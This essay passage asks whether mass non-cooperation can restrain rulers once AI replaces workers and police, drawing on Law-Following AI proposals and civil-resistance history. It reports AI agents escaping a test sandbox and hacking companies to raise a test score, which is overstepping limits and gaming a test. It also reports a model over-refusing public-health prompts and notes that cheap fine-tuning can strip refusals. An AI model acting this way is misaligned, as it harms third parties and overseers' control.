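If few people are left to refuse illegal orders, AI systems might refuse them instead. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, should obey the law even when their user tells them to break it. They want this above all for agents used in government, and for the core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

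The proposal extends an old principle about human employees. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a later analysis, explains that the law of agency assumes an agent has his own duty to obey the law, so an employer cannot escape responsibility by having someone else commit the crime. Earlier proposals would have had programmers translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current AI can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them. For example, an AI agent ordered to arrest every member of an opposition party would compare the order with the constitution and refuse.

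The most obvious weakness is that whoever controls the training can remove the refusal. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retrained a commercial OpenAI model to comply with harmful requests, using ten examples and spending under 20 cents. Newer models may be harder to alter through a company's public service, but a ruler who has the model's files can retrain it as often as he likes. Such changes can be ordinary. In 2025 the standard version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to correct this. The repair was sensible, but an engineer could use the same methods to make a model obey an illegal order.

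A ruler who can change the law may not need to retrain the model. In the American dispute, the department was asking for "all lawful uses", so a law-following AI might have done what Anthropic would not allow. Amodei gave the example that the government could buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes the general point that existing laws may not cover acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI's speed and scale.

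Accountability is also a problem when a machine refuses its government's orders. Unlike a soldier who refuses, it cannot explain itself to a court or go to prison if it was wrong, and the people who trained it to refuse may work for a private company that nobody elected. Hegseth objected to this when he said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. His objection has some force when the government is democratic and its order is lawful.

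Mistakes would make the problem worse. Suppose an automated police force receives 10,000 orders a day, ten of them unlawful, and judges 99 percent of each kind correctly. It will refuse about ten unlawful orders and 100 lawful ones. Any government would want a way to overrule the mistaken refusals. If the interior minister can overrule them, the system gives no protection against the minister. Giving that power only to an independent judge would protect people for as long as the minister obeys judges.

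A machine's refusal may be worth having even if engineers can remove it. The ruler has to find people able to remove it, tell them what he wants and wait while they test the result. Each of those people could refuse or leak the plan, and a delay of one evening was enough in Leipzig. The machine's refusal helps only if it is in place before the crisis and few people have permission to change it.

### Agents that exceed their authority

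Rulers can't fully trust their machines either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

The argument that a few people could seize power with AI depends on the machines doing what those people want. A ruler whose agents behaved like OpenAI's could not be sure of that. He might order them to watch the opposition and later discover that they had broken into his own interior ministry because it made the task easier. He would therefore still depend on staff to supervise them.

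The Serbian police held back partly because they knew people in the crowd, but nothing in the July incident suggests that an agent exceeding its authority would help the public. It could as easily use more force than the ruler had ordered. Because the incident happened in a hacking test, it is also a poor guide to how often agents would exceed their authority while processing tax returns.

Unreliability will not necessarily stop rulers from using such systems either. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that society has not rejected them.

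### Few people, each with more leverage

The few people an automated state still needs may each have great leverage, as the Iranian oil workers did, but a ruler can pay a small group better and watch it more closely. With an extra $1 billion a year, he could give 200,000 policemen $5,000 each, or 2,000 engineers $500,000 each. He could investigate all 2,000 engineers before hiring them and read their messages afterwards. Engineers paid that much might have little in common with people who had lost their jobs to the machines the engineers maintained.

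After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its government exempted many technology workers from conscription and offered them cheap mortgages. Its digital minister said that about 100,000 technology workers, or one in ten, left the country that year anyway. Leaving is a form of refusal that is easier for skilled people than for most, because employers abroad want them. The departures did not stop the war or the state's digital services, because enough workers stayed.

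The firms' aims may also differ from the public's. Anthropic objected to two uses of its model while supporting others that many protesters would oppose, such as offensive cyber operations. It also said that no private company should take part in operational military decisions. A campaign that relied on such a firm would get help only where the firm's limits matched the campaign's demands.

Technology workers have sometimes changed what their employer would do, but so far their refusals have not deprived a government of a capability for long, because another supplier was available. They would have much more leverage over an input that the ruler needed within days and could get from only one source. Chips come from few sources but last for years, while AI models must run constantly but come from many sources. Electricity and urgent repairs come closest to meeting both conditions, and the people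 who provide them are more likely than chip designers to live among the protesters.

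## Pressure through third parties and public opinion

In an automated state, few people would run power plants or repair machines. Everyone else would have to win over some of those workers, or others whose help the ruler needed. Writers on civil resistance studied this problem decades before it arose with AI, because some rulers have wanted a territory but had little need for the people living there.

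### Rulers who don't need the people they oppress

The political scientist Ralph Summy (1994) argued in *Nonviolence and the case of the extremely ruthless opponent* that the success of non-cooperation depends more on whether a ruler needs the resisters than on how ruthless he is. He was replying to the common objection that it works only against opponents with scruples. A brutal ruler who needs miners may have to bargain with them, while a much milder one can ignore people who supply him with nothing. Summy thought the worst brutality usually involved both a lack of need for the victims and a belief that they were less than human.

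Summy's example of a ruthless opponent that did need the resisters is the Soviet government during the 1953 strike at Vorkuta, a complex of labour camps that mined coal in the Arctic. In his account, sympathetic Russian guards slipped the prisoners supplies and carried leaflets between camps. The authorities then brought in soldiers who spoke no Russian, and the strike collapsed, though the prisoners won some of their demands. Summy describes 250,000 strikers holding out for over three months, but histories based on Soviet archives describe fewer than 20,000, who struck for about two weeks until troops opened fire. If he is right about the guards, the authorities used outsiders to cut off the prisoners' help, much as Bahrain's king later used foreign policemen.

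People whom a ruler doesn't depend on need to work through a third party that he does depend on. Summy argued that the American government didn't depend on the Vietnamese, but it did depend on American voters, soldiers and students. He made a similar argument about Black Americans in the South, who put pressure on southern officials through northern voters, Congress and the courts.

Neither example is as clear as he suggests. The Vietnamese communists were also fighting a war, and killed tens of thousands of American soldiers. Southern segregationists sometimes did depend on Black people, as the Montgomery bus boycott showed.

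### The great chain of nonviolence

The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung (1989) called this indirect pressure "the great chain of nonviolence" in an essay for a book on Israel and Palestine. A ruler may be unmoved by the suffering of a group he sees as socially distant, but he may listen to people more like himself. The resisters therefore approach the outsiders most willing to hear them, who influence others a little closer to power, and so on until the pressure reaches someone who can change the policy.

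A useful intermediary has to solve two separate problems, Galtung's distance and Summy's dependence. A sympathetic novelist may be easy to persuade but have nothing to withhold that the ruler needs. A chip maker could withhold a great deal, but may never have met anyone from the country concerned.

Long chains also break easily. If a campaign needs four links and each has a 70 percent chance of holding, the whole chain has a 24 percent chance of holding. With a second, independent chain of the same kind, the chance that at least one holds would rise to 42 percent.

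### The first intifada

In December 1987 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza began an uprising against Israeli occupation, the first intifada. *Palestinian resistance and nonviolence*, a history of their civil resistance, calls the first two years unarmed rather than nonviolent, because young men threw stones at soldiers. Most people took part in other ways, such as boycotting Israeli goods, growing their own vegetables, holding secret classes when the army closed the schools, and shutting their shops at midday on the instructions of an underground leadership.

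Palestinians also tried to build a chain like Galtung's. They began with Israeli peace groups, which could speak to Israelis closer to the political mainstream, and hoped that the United States would eventually press Israel to negotiate.

| Link | What it withheld | How much it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Palestinian workers, shoppers and officials | Work on strike days, purchases, and posts in the Israeli administration | Made the occupation more expensive, but cost their own families a great deal |
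| Israeli peace groups | Very little; they argued and demonstrated | Took the case for withdrawal to other Israelis |
| Israeli reservists | Service in the territories, for which nearly 200 went to prison | Too few to leave the army short of men |
| Israeli voters | Support for the Likud government in June 1992 | Brought in a government that negotiated with the Palestine Liberation Organization |
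| The US government | Guarantees for $10 billion in loans, from September 1991 | Probably the most expensive single pressure on the Likud government |

Israel wanted the loans to house immigrants from the collapsing Soviet Union, and President George H. W. Bush would not guarantee them while Israel kept expanding settlements in the occupied territories. He approved the guarantees after Likud lost the election. The uprising had made the occupation harder for Washington to ignore, but Bush also wanted a peace conference to satisfy the Arab governments that had joined him in the Gulf War. The chain therefore partly worked, with help from events Palestinians did not control. It led to negotiations and limited self-rule but did not end the occupation.

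### Replacing Palestinian workers

Palestinians had another possible source of leverage, because many worked in Israel, over half of them in construction. Farsakh (2002) reports in *Palestinian Labor Migration to Israel Since Oslo and Beyond* that about a third of all working Palestinians from the territories had jobs in Israel between 1970 and 1993. The number of these workers peaked at 115,600 in 1992, the fifth year of the uprising, so they evidently never withheld their labour for long. They made up only about 7 percent of the people working in Israel. A complete stoppage would have hurt Israeli builders badly and Palestinian households even more.

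Israel then made itself less dependent on Palestinian workers. From 1991 they needed a permit, which required a security clearance and a request from an employer. From 1993 Israel repeatedly closed the crossings after suicide attacks, for a total of 484 working days by 2000. By May 1996 fewer than 36,000 Palestinians were working in Israel, and more than a quarter of the Palestinian labour force was unemployed.

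*Incorporating Migrant Workers into the Israeli Labour Market?* describes how Israel recruited migrants to make up for the loss. They came from countries such as Thailand, Romania and the Philippines, and JTA's *Foreign Workers in Israel a Potential Social Time Bomb* cites an official figure of about 250,000, of whom 150,000 were working illegally. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *These Jobs Are Peace Casualties*, Israelis at first welcomed workers who had no political quarrel with them, but later began to fear that the migrants would stay.

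The replacement was neither quick nor permanent. By mid-2000, about 136,000 Palestinians were working in Israel and the settlements, a figure that includes East Jerusalem. After a second, much more violent uprising began that September, the number fell below 55,000. Israel shut out most Palestinian workers again after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In May 2024 it raised its quota for foreign workers to 3.3 percent of the population, about 330,000 people, but The Media Line's *Foreign Workers Replace Palestinian Labor in Israel, Face Hurdles* still reported a shortfall of 100,000.

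In the earlier model of refusal, Israel could replace little of the Palestinians' work in the first month but much more after several years. Most of the replacement came after the first intifada's peaceful strikes, so it cannot explain why those strikes achieved so little, but it would have weakened any later strike. Machines that could do building work might have the same effect, without the worry that replacement workers would settle in the country.

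### Outside pressure on South Africa and Indonesia

Resistance to apartheid is better evidence of what outsiders can add than of what people can achieve when nobody needs them, because South Africa's government needed Black workers. In July 1985, during a revolt in the townships, the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. Campaigners had spent years persuading churches, universities and city governments to move their money out of banks that made such loans. But Chase's chairman said the decision was about risk, so the unrest may have influenced him more than the campaigners did.

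On 1 September 1985 South Africa suspended repayment of about $14 billion, more than half of its foreign debt. Within two weeks the chairman of Anglo American, the country's largest company, led a group of businessmen to Zambia to meet the exiled African National Congress. The US Congress imposed trade and investment sanctions in 1986, over President Reagan's veto. The loss of credit probably hurt more than the loss of trade, because exporters could sell through middlemen but the government could not easily find other lenders. Even so, the government did not release Nelson Mandela until February 1990, after years of further resistance at home and with the Cold War ending.

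East Timor comes closer to the case Summy had in mind. Indonesia invaded in 1975 to control the territory, and had nearly 200 million people by the 1990s, so it hardly needed the labour of fewer than a million Timorese. Outsiders eventually withheld much more than the Timorese could. After the Dili massacre of 1991, the US Congress cut off a military training programme. In August 1999, 78.5 percent of Timorese voters chose independence, and militias backed by the Indonesian army responded by killing over a thousand people. President Clinton suspended all military ties on 9 September, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank made clear that their lending was at risk. Indonesia still depended on emergency loans after the Asian financial crisis, and on 12 September its president agreed to let in an international force.

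Nearly eight years passed between the massacre and the vote for independence, which suggests that outrage alone was not enough. The financial crisis had brought down the dictator Suharto in 1998 and left his successor dependent on foreign lenders. If Indonesia had been as rich as an oil monarchy, the same footage and campaigners might have achieved much less.

### How backfire works

Foreign governments usually need a reason to act, and repression can provide one. Randle (1994), in *The Dynamics of Nonviolent Action*, traces the idea of backfire to the American writer Richard Gregg, who argued in the 1930s that an attacker loses his moral balance when his victim neither hits back nor shows fear. Sharp later put more weight on other people's reactions. Members of the public may join the resistance, foreign governments may impose sanctions, and the ruler's police and officials may turn against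 him.

A drone has no moral balance to lose, so Gregg's effect could work only on the people who operate it or give it orders. Sharp's version requires only onlookers, who may be more horrified when a machine attacks unarmed people than when a person does.

In November 1989, Czechoslovak police beat student demonstrators in Prague, and the news set off mass protests. Randle notes that staff at state television voted overwhelmingly to broadcast the demonstrations live and show a film of the beatings. The students had witnesses, and the film made their account credible to viewers, whose cooperation the government needed to survive.

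Rulers try to prevent this. Brian Martin describes five of their methods in *Justice Ignited* (2007). Officials hide what happened, disparage the victims, offer another explanation, set up an inquiry that leads nowhere, and intimidate or bribe people who might talk.

**Witnesses.** In 1983 Indonesian troops killed about 200 people around the Timorese village of Kraras, a death toll similar to that in Dili. Nobody filmed it, and the outside world hardly reacted. The Cold War also made Western governments more forgiving in 1983, but the lack of pictures must have helped Indonesia. Less visible repression could leave more of a government's actions without witnesses. If software blocks a dissident's bank card or cancels a train ticket, there is nothing to film, and the victim may not know whether it was a punishment or a fault.

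Quiet repression can still come to light when it affects many people at once. In 2022, the health codes of 1,317 bank customers in Henan turned red. The customers compared their phones and complained online, and the authorities eventually punished five officials. A more careful government would spread such penalties over several months and give a different excuse for each.

**Credible evidence.** Synthetic media let a government flood the internet with fake footage of atrocities, then dismiss real footage as another fake. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that politicians gained support by falsely calling a true scandal misinformation. The tactic worked when people had read about the scandal but largely failed when they had seen it on video. The experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, before convincing fake video was easy to make, so video may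 offer less protection now. Resisters can respond with recordings from several angles, named witnesses and medical records. Such evidence takes longer to collect and check than a single clip takes to spread, and outrage may fade in the meantime.

**An audience whose support counts.** Evidence of repression achieves little if the people who see it approve of the repression or have no support to withdraw. During marches at Gaza's border fence in 2018 and 2019, Israeli snipers shot large numbers of unarmed people, often on camera. Israel said that its troops were protecting the border from attackers. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that the crackdown could continue because most Israelis supported it and Western governments kept sending aid. If so, people who could have stopped the shooting saw the evidence and chose not to act. Automation would affect this condition most directly, because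 the ruler would depend on fewer police, officials and taxpayers who might withdraw their support in disgust.

### What survives if people aren't needed

Resisters can influence a ruler because he needs them, because they disrupt something he values, or because they persuade someone. Automation threatens the first source of influence by definition.

People can cause disruption even when the ruler doesn't need them. In February 2022 protesters with a small number of vehicles blocked the Ambassador Bridge between Canada and the United States for six days. Car factories on both sides had to cut production because they relied on the bridge, although they didn't need the protesters themselves. Police then cleared the bridge, and a ruler with plenty of reliable machines could do that sooner. Disruption might therefore fail against automated policing by a ruler who didn't mind whom he hurt.

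Persuasion can still work as long as someone who can be persuaded controls something important. In Galtung's chain, the resisters may only be able to persuade the nearest link, but the last link has to withhold something the ruler depends on.

Pessimists can reply that this only moves the problem elsewhere. Congress acted on South Africa partly because its members wanted votes, and banks listened to campaigners partly because they wanted deposits. If the foreign government also depended on income from AI, and the bank earned its money from automated companies, neither would have as much reason to listen. One such change can greatly weaken a whole chain. In the example with four links, lowering a single link's chance from 70 to 10 percent reduces the overall chance of success from 24 to about 3 percent.

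The reply is sound if all important countries automate, but they are unlikely to do so at the same speed. A ruler who automated early would face foreign governments that still needed their own citizens' work. Voters also have power that does not come from their work, and they would keep it as long as their governments held fair elections and obeyed the results. The chain could therefore still be useful over a few decades, though whether it would last longer is conjecture.

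Rivalry within the elite offers another opening. In February 1986 the Philippine defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and a general, Fidel Ramos, turned against the dictator Ferdinand Marcos with only a few hundred soldiers. Hundreds of thousands of civilians surrounded their camps, and the troops Marcos sent would not drive through them. The rebels needed the crowd for protection and public approval rather than for its labour. An automated state would still have ministers, generals and company owners who distrusted one another, and one of them might again look for public support. That support would be worth seeking only if it could affect the outcome, for example because the machines' operators were unwilling to kill the crowd.

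Few rulers could make all their own chips, medicines and spare parts, so foreign trade would probably remain a weakness too. But trade can protect a ruler when his trading partners depend on him. In October 2018 Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul. Turkey had audio recordings of the killing, and the CIA concluded that the crown prince had ordered it. President Trump nevertheless stood by the Saudi government, citing its arms purchases and its role in keeping oil prices down. Other governments might likewise stand by an automated state that sold computing power or AI services to much of the world.
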